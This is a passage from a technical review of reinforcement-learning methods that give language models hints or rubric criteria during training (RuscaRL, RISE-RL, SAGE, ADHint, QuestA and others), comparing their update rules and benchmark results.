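| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Of the 33 points the 7B model gained, 28.6 came from scoring with the rubric and 4.4 from showing the model criteria. Showing criteria helped the two Qwen3 models more, and the 30B one finished slightly above OpenAI's o3 (59.8), a commercial reasoning model from 2025. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, showing criteria raised the 7B model's score from 56.5 to 65.3. The effect was smaller outside medicine. The 7B model gained 2.4 points on WritingBench and between 0.2 and 1.7 on two instruction-following tests, and it lost 0.2 on a creative-writing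 test.

The choice of judge mattered as much as showing the criteria. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the training judge, Qwen3-32B, with the faster Qwen3-30B-A3B, RuscaRL's HealthBench score fell from 56.4 to 48.9. The two judges had agreed with human experts almost equally well (Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). If switching between such similarly accurate judges can change the score by 7.5 points, the 4.4-point gain from showing the criteria is less certain than its small error bars suggest.

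Some evidence suggests that the criteria help by widening the range of responses the model explores. Zhou and colleagues compared each test response's probability, averaged per token, under the trained model and the starting model. After RuscaRL, 321 of the 500 responses were more than twice as likely per token as under the starting model, compared with 45 after training on rubric scores alone. Novel responses are not always better, though. The one with the second-largest increase scored no higher than the starting model's answer. The benefit also shrank when the 7B model was first trained to imitate answers from GPT-4.1, with RuscaRL scoring 56.9 and rubric scores alone 55.5. For the base version of the same model, the order reversed, with RuscaRL at 35.4 and rubric scores alone at 36.5. A model already trained on good answers presumably needs less help finding them.

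The method depends on the rubric being right, because the rubric supplies both the hints in the prompt and the reward. When Zhou and colleagues flipped the sign of every criterion's points, training with RuscaRL lowered the 7B model's score from 23.4 to 8.2. MeRF's policy recovered from a reversed description because its verifier still used the true scores, but in the RuscaRL experiment the judge also rewarded the wrong behavior.

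Hou and colleagues could not reproduce RuscaRL's advantage. In their runs, Qwen3-4B scored 52.0 on HealthBench after training with rubric scores alone and 43.5 after RuscaRL. Qwen3-14B scored 57.9 and 50.9 respectively, and its creative-writing score fell from 64.9 before training to 42.8 after RuscaRL. Part of the gap may come from the training settings. They ran RuscaRL with its published settings, which differ from their rubric-only settings in the penalty on drift from the starting model, among other things. They also trained on a different collection of rubrics.

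In two of these runs, the average training reward collapsed after about 100 of the 500 steps, when the schedule removed the criteria. Some drop is unavoidable because the policy loses help that had been raising its scores. More worryingly, the reward had still not returned to its earlier level by the end of training.

### Which parts of the schedules mattered

Zhou and colleagues tested each schedule separately on the 7B model. Within each group, giving rollouts graded shares of the criteria did better than giving all the criteria to every rollout, to half of them or to none. Over the course of training, withdrawing the criteria abruptly did better than reducing them linearly or along several curves, and much better than never withdrawing them. They argue that long exposure makes the policy depend on the criteria and pay less attention to the question.

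A separate baseline supports this. Following MeRF's approach, Zhou and colleagues showed the full rubric to every rollout throughout training. The 7B model then scored 36.8 on HealthBench, far below the 52.0 it reached without seeing any criteria. An accurate description of the reward had helped on logic puzzles but hurt here, probably because MeRF's rules contained nothing about the solution, while a full rubric contains most of the answer. A policy that sees the rubric gets little practice in working out what an answer needs.

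RuscaRL's HealthBench results are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose α and t₀ by comparing runs on HealthBench, and training with rubric scores alone doesn't have these settings. However, they report that RuscaRL stayed ahead over a wide range of values. The best time to withdraw help may also vary by model, since they set t₀ to 0.1 for the 30B models and 0.3 for a 3B Llama model.

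### Comparing rollouts that had different amounts of help

The graded shares create a difficulty for GRPO. A rollout that saw ten criteria will usually earn more than one that saw none, so part of its advantage reflects its prompt and not the quality of its answer. One can write the reward of rollout i as

R_i = b(k_i) + e_i

where b(k_i) is the average reward the policy would earn on this question with k_i criteria in the prompt, and e_i is how far this response lies above or below that average. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from every reward, which leaves the differences in b(k_i) in place. In a made-up group of four rollouts, this can happen:

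| Criteria in the prompt | Usual reward with that prompt | Actual reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last response came from the plain prompt and was better than the policy's usual response to that prompt, yet the update makes it less likely. The update also makes the first response more likely, although it was poor for a prompt with so much help. Methods that give a hint to only some rollouts in a group can have the same problem.

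RuscaRL's approach is partly defensible because the judge applied the full rubric to all four responses. The ones that earned 0.7 are therefore better by that measure, and raising their probability under the plain prompt teaches the policy to write them without help. But the update then partly imitates the helped responses at the expense of good unaided ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested which prompt the update should use. GRPO scales each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and either probability can be computed with or without the criteria in the prompt. The 7B model scored 56.4 on HealthBench when both were computed with the plain prompt, as in RuscaRL. It scored 44.8 when only the old probability included the criteria, which is the standard correction that Tang and colleagues build on, and 45.7 when both did. Both of these scores are below the 52.0 from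 rubric scores alone, so RuscaRL's gain depends on leaving the criteria out of the update even though the responses were generated with them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the correction's poor result to noisy ratios. Liao and colleagues found that keeping the hint in the update worked better in mathematics, so neither choice is best for every method.

Hou and colleagues avoid the unequal comparison by grouping only the rollouts that had no help. Their method, RISE-RL, first samples eight responses from the plain prompt and computes GRPO advantages among those eight. It then ranks each criterion by its weight times the number of responses that missed it. In the burn example, if all eight responses failed to ask about size (weight 1) and two failed to say when to see a doctor (weight 3), the criteria would score 8 and 6, so the question about size would rank first. RISE-RL adds up to five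 of the top criteria to the prompt and samples eight more responses. It keeps those that score higher than the average plain response on the full rubric and trains the policy to imitate them under the plain prompt, with more weight on tokens the policy would otherwise be unlikely to write.

When Hou and colleagues put both kinds of rollout back into one group, the 4B model did worse on all four writing and health benchmarks they tested. This is the most direct evidence that the unequal comparison is harmful. With the 4B model, RISE-RL averaged 57.5 over eight benchmarks, compared with 56.2 for rubric scores alone. With the 14B model, the averages were 70.5 and 67.2. Some of this gain comes from extra computation. On two writing benchmarks, RISE-RL's lead with the 4B model was 2.3 points at the same number of steps, but 1.2 points when the rubric-only run trained for about the same amount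 of time.

The choice of criteria mattered too. In science, showing the 4B model five random criteria raised its score on ResearchQA, which asks for long scholarly answers, from 74.5 to 76.1, but lowered its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions, from 47.7 to 42.9. With criteria ranked by weight and misses, the scores were 77.1 and 49.1. GPQA scores vary by a few points between repeated tests of the same model, so only the larger GPQA differences are meaningful.

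Hou and colleagues also varied the step at which the 14B model stopped seeing criteria in health training:

| Criteria withdrawn at step | Average over three health benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 (never shown) | 70.9 |
| 20 | 72.0 |
| 40 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 72.0 |
| Never withdrawn | 71.1 |

Withdrawing the criteria at any point between steps 20 and 100 beat both extremes, so the exact timing seems to matter less than withdrawing them at some point. A rule that withdraws them once the training reward has risen by 0.1 did at least as well on average as a hand-picked step, in both writing and science. *AutoScaffold* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of household tasks, where a teacher model writes the guidance. Giving guidance to every group of rollouts gave a success rate of 86.0%, slightly below the 86.7% from reinforcement learning without guidance.

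### Showing criteria only for weak capabilities

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL), which identifies weaknesses that recur across questions, whereas RISE-RL identifies the criteria that the policy misses on one question. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for science questions into six broad capabilities, such as quantitative derivation, causal explanation and the assessment of evidence.

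Before each update, the policy writes four test responses to every question in the batch from the plain prompt. RSRL estimates each capability as a weighted average of the scores on these responses (one third) and the policy's record on other questions (two thirds). For example, if the four responses average 0.2 on assessing evidence and the record is 0.5, the estimate is 0.4. RSRL picks the weakest capability for the question and offers help only if the estimate is below about 0.71 and few or none of the test responses meet the relevant criteria. Help therefore ends when these measurements improve, not on a fixed schedule.

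When help is active, it affects four of the eight training rollouts. RSRL does not simply sample them from a prompt with criteria. For each token, it computes the probabilities under the plain prompt, a prompt with the criteria and a prompt with neutral advice. It then adjusts the plain probabilities toward tokens that the criteria favor more than the neutral advice does:

q(v) ∝ p(v) × e^(η δ(v))

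Here p(v) is the plain probability of token v, δ(v) measures how much more the criteria favor v than neutral advice does, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Using neutral advice as the baseline separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of a longer prompt. At the published settings, the exponential factor can't exceed about 1.07, so the adjustment is very small.

The update uses the plain prompt. To account for the two ways of sampling, RSRL multiplies each response's part of the update by

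ω = P / (½P + ½Q)

where P and Q are the probabilities of the whole response under plain and adjusted sampling. A response that the plain policy would rarely write gets a small weight, and no weight can exceed 2. RSRL also shifts the advantages toward responses that do well on the weak capability.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,460 science questions and compared RSRL with RuscaRL directly:

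| Benchmark | Before training | Rubric scores only | RuscaRL | RSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 64.5 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.8 | 45.2 | 41.9 | 47.6 |
| RubricHub | 50.8 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

RSRL has the highest score on all four, although its lead over rubric scores alone on RubricHub is only 0.08 points. RuscaRL again does not beat rubric scores alone, this time in runs with the same starting model, questions and number of training rollouts. This finding and Hou and colleagues' results make it doubtful that RuscaRL's gains carry over to other models and data without new tuning.

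It is less clear that RSRL's own gains come from the criteria. On 128 questions, the full method scored 55.4, which fell to 48.4 without the adjusted sampling and to 48.5 without the shift in advantages. But training with rubric scores alone reached 54.3 on the same questions, so using either part alone did about six points worse than using neither, which is odd if both parts are useful. Huang and colleagues also measured the adjustment directly on 900 questions. At normal strength, it raised the score for the weak capability by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At four times that strength, the gain was 0.013, but the difference between the two strengths could be chance. In a separate run of 50 updates, RuscaRL finished ahead of RSRL, averaging 51.2 against 50.3 over the six capabilities.

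## How a hint restores the learning signal

Advantage collapse is less common with rubric scores, but with a right-or-wrong reward it can stop a model from learning anything from hard problems. Hints are meant to make those problems usable for training.

### The chance of a mixed group

With a right-or-wrong reward, the policy can learn only from a mixed group, in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. Let p be the chance that a single rollout succeeds and G the number of rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. Every other outcome is a mixed group, so the chance of one is

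u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For eight rollouts, this gives:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

Liao and colleagues prove that the curve is symmetric, with a single peak at p = 0.5. A hint that raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore raises the share of mixed groups from 8% to 99%. If the hint gives away so much that p reaches 0.95, only 34% of groups are mixed, because every rollout succeeds in most of the others. At p = 0.99, the policy learns as rarely as it did without the hint. A wide range of hint strengths still works, though, since at least 83% of groups are mixed at any p from 0.2 to 0.8.

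Mixed groups also differ in how large an update they produce. Under Dr. GRPO, the update scales with the variance of the group's rewards, which averages (G − 1)/G × p(1 − p). With eight rollouts, this average is 0.22 at p = 0.5, 0.04 at p = 0.95 and 0.009 at p = 0.01. It peaks at p = 0.5, as does the chance of getting a mixed group, but it falls faster on both sides.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often advantage collapse happens in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on 200 Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, using groups of four. In 74% of the groups, every advantage was zero, and 83% of all responses earned no reward. If every response had the same 17% chance of success, the formula would predict collapse in only 48% of groups. The real figure was higher because successes were concentrated on easier exercises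 or later in training. The policy can therefore learn nothing from many problems even when its average success rate is respectable.

### Raising the hint until a rollout succeeds

Liao and colleagues call their method Self-hint Aligned GRPO with Privileged Supervision (SAGE). It needs a reference solution for every training problem, and it handles each problem as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts from the plain prompt.
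2. If all eight fail, the policy reads the reference solution and writes a hint at the weakest of three levels. It then writes eight new rollouts with that hint in the prompt.
3. If these fail too, the hint goes up a level. The search ends with the first group that contains a success, or after level 3.
4. GRPO computes advantages within the last group only and updates the policy under the prompt that produced it.

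One of their example problems is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The level 1 hint is to write both numerals as ordinary expressions in b. The level 2 hint is that if b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two that cancels b. The level 3 hint gives such a combination, (9b + 7) − 9(b + 7), and the next step, which is to list the divisors of the constant that remains. The policy still has to work out that the constant is −56, find the bases 21 and 49, and add them to get 70.

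Each time a problem comes up, SAGE starts with the plain prompt, so it stops giving hints once the policy can solve the problem without them. In the run with Llama-3.2-3B, fewer problems needed hints as training went on. The theory behind SAGE favors a success rate near one half, but SAGE uses a cruder rule and stops at the first hint level that produces at least one correct rollout. If a level 2 hint makes all eight rollouts correct, SAGE still stops there, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

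All eight rollouts in a group share one hint, and the formula gives a reason not to spread effort over many hints. Suppose one hint gives the policy a 5% chance of success and another gives it a 95% chance. The average is 50%, but only 34% of groups will be mixed, whichever hint SAGE picks. A single hint with a 50% chance of success would make 99% of groups mixed.

Liao and colleagues trained three models on 15,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks with the plain prompt, and the share of training problems for which no rollout was ever correct.

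| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SAGE | Never solved, GRPO | Never solved, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 23.9 | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 42.3 | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.7 | 70.0 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

SAGE's gains over GRPO are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points. Llama gained the most and also had the most unsolved problems, as expected if hints work by making such problems usable. The Qwen3 result is harder to explain this way, because SAGE rescued only about 45 more problems than GRPO did. Nearly all of Qwen3's gain came from AIME25, where accuracy rose from 45.0 to 52.1, or about two problems out of 30. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was under 0.2 points. All scores are from each run's best checkpoint.

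Hints made a larger difference when Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on 4,500 problems that had never been solved in ordinary training. Without hints, average accuracy rose from 53.3 to 54.1 and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting on the few problems the model could solve. With SAGE, it reached 59.2.

Training Qwen2.5-7B took 25.3 hours with GRPO and about 58 hours, or 2.3 times as long, with SAGE, because a problem that the policy still fails with the first two hints requires four groups of rollouts. A faster version, SAGE-LIGHT, raises a problem's hint by one level if the policy solved it less than 35% of the time in the previous pass through the data. It samples one group per problem and takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO, but its gains were only 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

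Because the runs had equal numbers of steps, some of SAGE's gain may come from its extra rollouts. But extra rollouts alone are an inefficient fix for very hard problems. At p = 0.01, going from 8 rollouts to 32 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 28%. A hint that lifts p to 0.2 raises that chance to 83% with only 8 rollouts.

### When to give a hint

The condition for giving a hint can matter more than whether hints are used at all. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) introduced Guide-GRPO, tried three conditions for giving hints on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

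| When the policy gets a hint | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary GRPO) | 49.3 |
| When all plain rollouts fail | 51.0 |
| When fewer than a quarter succeed | 50.5 |
| Always | 41.0 |

The untrained model scored 38.4, so constant hints removed most of the benefit of training. Nath and colleagues think that too much guidance keeps a model from developing robust reasoning of its own. The mixed-group formula suggests another reason, since a hint on a problem that the policy already solves half the time can only make mixed groups rarer. With hints reserved for complete failures, the method also raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model, which is large for this literature, from 52.9 to 56.3.

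Other methods adjust the size of the hint. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, use the opening part of a stronger model's solution as the hint and make it longer when more of the plain rollouts fail:

hint share = w_max × share of plain rollouts that fail

The method adds a small random amount to this share. With w_max at 0.2, a problem on which six of eight rollouts fail gets about the first 15% of its solution as a hint. In tests on problems with images, 0.2 was the best setting, and it kept the average reward of hinted rollouts between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the peak of u(p). Longer hints made the model worse. The more common approach gives every problem the same share of its solution and shrinks that share over time. Replacing the adaptive rule with this approach lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 58.6 to 57.6, and the policy's entropy rose sharply late in training.

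Simply stopping hints after a fixed point in training may also be enough. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) trains a small and a large model together and gives the small model the first tokens of a solution as a hint. Training was unstable when hints were given in every iteration, and giving them only during the first epoch was generally sufficient.

### Which prompt the update should use

When the optimizer updates on a hinted rollout, GRPO takes the ratio of the rollout's new probability to its old one, and the hint can be in the prompt for both probabilities, for neither, or for only the old one.

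Suppose that, after a hint to cancel b, the policy writes the token "subtract" with probability 0.6, and that without the hint the probability would be 0.03. At the start of the update, the new and old policies are the same, so the ratios are:

| Update | New probability | Old probability | Ratio for "subtract" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hint | with hint | with hint | 1 |
| Drop the hint without correction | plain | plain | 1 |
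| Drop the hint with correction | plain | with hint | 0.05 |

SAGE keeps the hint, so the successful step gets full credit. The improvement still has to carry over to the prompt without the hint, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a hint can restore the learning signal without improving the policy's performance on that prompt.

Dropping the hint without correction trains the policy directly on the plain prompt and also gives full credit, but it treats the solution as if the policy had written it unaided. A token the policy would almost never choose then gets as large a weight as one it chooses routinely. In SAGE's ablation, this version scored 56.5, below the 58.3 of a simpler method that kept the hint but always used level 2. Nath and colleagues also found that leaving the hint out of the old probability made training unstable.

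In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can write Python code to crop or measure them. When all eight rollouts from the plain prompt fail, a stronger model solves the problem, and the steps of its verified solution, without the final answer, become a hint. The policy writes eight more rollouts with the hint. The optimizer then adjusts their probabilities under the plain prompt, using the corrected ratio from Nath and colleagues. Wang and colleagues dropped the hint from the update to keep the model from relying on hints. Adding hints raised average accuracy over 13 benchmarks from 57.1 to 57.6 with an ordinary reward, and from 57.8 to 59.0 with a reward that also discouraged unnecessary tool use. This ablation compares training with and without hints, so it doesn't show whether dropping the hint from the update works better than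 keeping it.

A drawback of the correction, easiest to see for whole responses, is that it shrinks the credit for successes and increases the penalty for failures. Let p be the success rate with the plain prompt and q the higher rate with the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on average, an exact correction multiplies the credit for successes by p/q and the penalty for failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q). If a hint raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5, the average success keeps 2% of its credit and the average failure gets 1.98 times its penalty.

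Agrawal and colleagues see this as a virtue, because a solution copied from the hint loses most of its credit while one the model could have found by itself keeps it. But it also limits what a hint can do. An exact correction makes the expected update equal to that of ordinary training on the plain prompt, which is small when p is small and zero when p is zero. The hint then changes how often a group produces an update, but not the average update. In the analysis by Nath and colleagues, the predicted gain from hints is also zero when the plain policy has no chance of success.

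In practice, these methods use a looser correction that weights each token by its own ratio, whereas the exact version multiplies the ratios of all tokens in the response. If a hint makes three tokens twenty times more likely and leaves the others unchanged, the exact weight for the whole response is 1/8,000. Separate weights reduce the credit for only those three tokens and leave the rest of the solution at full weight. The policy can therefore learn more from a hinted success, but the update no longer matches the exact objective.

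GRPO normally uses clipping to limit the effect of ratios outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and hinted rollouts produce many ratios below that range. For a token with such a low ratio, the standard formula cancels the update if the rollout failed but not if it succeeded, so the model learns less from failures. In the runs by Nath and colleagues, training with clipping diverged after about 50 steps, and they removed it. Wang and colleagues kept clipping in their objective, as did Agrawal and colleagues, so it doesn't always make training diverge.

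Agrawal and colleagues tested the corrected update on 595 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts, using opening sections of the reference solutions as hints. They compared two versions of the corrected update with their own versions of POPE and BREAD, two earlier methods that keep the hint in the update. The first corrected version chooses hints before training, as POPE does, and the second chooses them during training, as BREAD does. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

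| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | POPE | Corrected, hints chosen before | BREAD | Corrected, hints chosen during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 29.5 | 30.8 |
| 3B | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| 1.5B | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 18.9 |

The corrected update scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher in every matched pair. Agrawal and colleagues argue that small models are worse at transferring a skill from the hinted prompt to the plain one. Consistent with this, BREAD scored below GRPO on the two smaller models, but POPE scored slightly above GRPO, and each of the smaller models had only one run. For the 7B model, most of the lead over POPE came from Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions on which scores varied by about two points between runs. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, the corrected update and POPE both scored 51.4.

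Gains on the hard training problems were modest for every method. Without the hint, the 7B model solved them in 6.2% of attempts after training with the corrected update, 1.0% after GRPO, and 6.8% after POPE.

These results do not settle the choice, since RuscaRL did best when it dropped the hint without a correction. The results probably disagree partly because the studies used different kinds of hint. The less a hint changes the policy's token probabilities, the closer the three ratios are, and the less the choice matters. Agrawal and colleagues therefore recommend the shortest hint that produces a success.

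### Hinted and unhinted rollouts in one group

When all the plain rollouts fail and some hinted ones succeed, a developer could pool the two sets to get a group with both successes and failures. This compares rollouts that received different amounts of help, as RuscaRL's graded criteria also do.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that pooling hinted and plain rollouts could damage the policy's ability to solve problems without hints. During training, the average reward of hinted rollouts kept rising while that of plain rollouts collapsed. Their explanation is that most successes come from hinted rollouts, which are easier, so the policy learns to continue another model's solution instead of producing its own.

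ADHint still pools the two kinds of rollout but adjusts the advantages. It multiplies each positive advantage by the group's average reward divided by the average for that kind of rollout, and divides each negative advantage by the same factor. For example, suppose two of eight plain rollouts succeed and six of eight hinted ones do:

| Rollout | Number | Pooled advantage | ADHint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
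| Plain, correct | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Plain, wrong | 6 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Hinted, correct | 6 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Hinted, wrong | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |

With ordinary pooling, the plain rollouts' advantages add up to −4 and the hinted rollouts' to +4. After the adjustment, the advantages of each kind add up to +1. If every plain rollout fails, the adjustment shrinks their penalties to zero, and only the hinted rollouts affect the update.

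Removing the adjustment lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 58.6 to 57.7 with one greedy answer per question, and from 59.2 to 57.7 over eight sampled answers. These drops are much smaller than one would expect from the collapse in the training curves, and the model still did better than with ordinary GRPO (56.5 and 57.2). StepHint, an earlier method that pools plain rollouts with hinted ones and complete reference solutions, scored far lower in the same tests, at 25.6. It differs from ADHint in other ways too, so pooling may not be the main cause of its low score.

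Guide-GRPO also pools hinted and plain rollouts, but it adds the hinted ones only when every plain rollout fails. Its accuracy without hints started below that of ordinary GRPO and later overtook it. SAGE avoids the problem by discarding the failed plain group, which wastes those rollouts. Beacon avoids it by keeping both groups and computing their advantages separately.

### Refreshed hints and fixed ones

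The right strength for a hint changes as the policy learns. A hint that gives an even chance of success in the first week of training may give a 95% chance in the second, and the share of mixed groups would drop from 99% to 34%. Liao and colleagues use this argument to justify having the current policy rewrite the hint each time. They tested it on the 4,500 hard problems against a fixed hint written by the untrained policy and a fixed one written by GPT-5:

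| Hint level | Rewritten during training | Fixed, own hint | Fixed, GPT-5 hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 2, trained twice as long | 58.3 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

Rewriting the hint had a clear advantage in the longer run, where a fixed hint has more time to become outdated. At level 3, it made no difference compared with the model's own fixed hint. Some of the benefit comes from variety, because rotating through ten hints written before training raised the longer run's score from 55.4 to 56.3. With rewritten hints, the score was two points higher than that.

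Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, a study of product recommendation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next item a shopper would review. The model names an item with a four-token code that runs from a broad category to the exact product. If the first token is wrong, the answer is wrong regardless of the other three, so whole groups of answers often receive no reward.

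The hint here is the start of the correct code. Before reinforcement learning, the model tries each training example with no hint, then with one, two and three tokens of the code, making 16 guesses each time. The shortest hint that leads to a correct guess stays with that example throughout training. At the end of training, the hints had cut the share of groups with no signal from about 55% to 12% on art supplies and from about 63% to 17% on musical instruments.

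Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared these fixed hints with hints whose length was recalculated during training. Fixed hints did better on most measures, although recalculated hints did slightly better on a few that count only the top recommendations. The researchers suggest that recalculation keeps shifting the training target toward whichever examples look hardest at the moment. Fixed hints also require less computation, since the search happens only once.

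Having more mixed groups improved some measures of performance but not others. On musical instruments, the full method ranked the right item among its top 50 suggestions in 19.9% of cases, up from 16.8% with ordinary GRPO, but ranked it in the top five in only 10.1%, down from 10.3%. The full method also trains the model to reproduce the hinted tokens, but hints alone raised the top-50 share to 19.4%, which is most of the gain.

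Liao and colleagues rewrote the text of a hint but kept its level constant, whereas Zhang, Yin and colleagues recalculated how much of the answer to reveal. The evidence from mathematics is mixed on whether adjusting the amount of help improves results. SAGE's rising hint levels beat a constant level 2 by 0.9 points, but in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, fixed hints beat adaptive ones on all three models, by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

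A likely reason is that a constant hint level doesn't adjust for differences between problems, while the fixed hints in the other two studies were already the shortest that worked for each problem. Most of the benefit may come from fitting the hint to the problem at the start. Agrawal and colleagues also kept the plain version of every problem in the training set with the hinted one, so their policy could learn from the plain version as soon as it began to solve it.

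### Adding easier problems instead

Writing hints requires a reference solution or a stronger model. A simpler remedy is to leave the hard problems as they are and add easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a graph-search task that their starting model never solved. Rewards for partial progress, more precise credit for individual steps, and incentives for varied attempts all failed to get training started. When they added easier versions of the task, without changing the learning algorithm, the model began to learn and eventually solved the hard version.

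In a blog post about the same experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that adding only very easy examples did not help, but that mixing in all the easier versions they had did help, without any search for the ideal difficulty. A plausible explanation, based on the mixed-group formula, is that a broad mixture includes problems the policy solves some of the time, and learning from these raises its chances on slightly harder ones. With only very easy examples, there may be no problems of intermediate difficulty to learn from.

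This approach avoids the question of which prompt to use in the update, because every rollout comes from the plain prompt. It depends on having easier problems that exercise the same skill. Researchers can make a graph puzzle as small as they like, but an olympiad problem may require an idea that no easier problem in the training set contains. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one task, so it is unclear how far their result extends to mathematics or programming.

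None of these studies directly compares hints with easier problems on the same task, but SAGE's results suggest that the two partly substitute for each other. Hints added about five points for Qwen3-4B when it trained only on problems it had never solved, and 1.3 points when it trained on problems of all difficulties. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in response length and number of rollouts. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the gains that Agrawal and colleagues report. Their GRPO baseline trained only on problems that the model had failed 64 times in a row, and mixing in some easier problems would have made it harder to beat.

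## What a hint contains and who writes it

Hints range from a single theorem to most of a worked solution, and this choice determines how much of the work the policy still has to do. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder of 7^100 on division by 13. The answer is 9. A developer could add any of these hints:

| Kind of hint | Text | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a reference solution | "By Fermat's little theorem, 7^12 leaves remainder 1. Since 100 = 8 × 12 + 4, 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4." | Find the remainder of 7^4 |
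| Plan | "Find a power of 7 that leaves remainder 1, use it to shrink the exponent, then compute the rest." | Find the power and do all the arithmetic |
| Theorem | "If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p." | See how the theorem applies, shrink the exponent and do the arithmetic |
| Bare answer | "The answer is 9." | Nothing that the verifier checks |

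The opening of the solution contains the only real idea in the problem, so a model that continues from there practices little except arithmetic. The plan and the theorem each supply part of the idea, and the model has to work out how to apply it to these numbers. A model given only the answer can still write out a derivation, but it earns the same reward for just repeating 9.

*A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) divides hints into those written for one training problem and those kept in a shared store for many problems. The store can stay fixed or grow during training. Hints for one problem are either trajectories (complete or partial solutions) or scaffolds (such as plans, theorems and feedback on failed attempts). The survey also counts MeRF's scoring rules as a scaffold, so its definition of a hint is broader than the one used here.

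Zhang, Nie and colleagues describe a trade-off between trajectories and scaffolds. Trajectories give a direct signal on hard problems but restrict exploration, while scaffolds leave the model more freedom but are harder to write and may not be enough for the hardest problems. The survey classes the bare answer as a scaffold, even though it leaves the model less to do than most partial solutions.

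### Openings of reference solutions

A developer who uses the start of a reference solution as a hint has to decide how much of it to include. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same share for every problem at a given stage. They selected about 26,000 hard problems from a public collection with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt contained the first half of the solution for 100 training steps, then the first quarter for another 1,900. They took these openings from the final write-up, not from the long exploratory reasoning before it. At each stage, they kept only problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint.

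This filter matters because half a solution makes most of the problems too easy. Before training, Li and colleagues gave their 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model eight attempts at each problem, with different shares of the solution in the prompt:

| Share of solution shown | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,812 | 15,838 | 6,391 |
| 10% | 3,589 | 15,946 | 6,506 |
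| 25% | 3,155 | 15,727 | 7,159 |
| 50% | 143 | 8,157 | 17,741 |

Showing the model half of a solution makes nearly every problem solvable, but it cuts the number of mixed groups by almost half because the model then solves most problems on every attempt. Showing it a quarter of the solution makes only 657 of the 3,812 unsolved problems solvable and barely changes the number of mixed groups.

Tested without hints, the trained model averaged 63.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 53.1 before training. Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning on hard problems, since a run with the same data and no hints reached 60.4. The hints added the rest. The hinted run also learned faster, reaching 61.1 after 1,100 steps, while the run without hints took 2,000 steps to reach 60.4. A run that showed half the solution throughout scored 60.3, no better than the run without hints, so the hints'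 contribution to the final score depended on switching to shorter ones.

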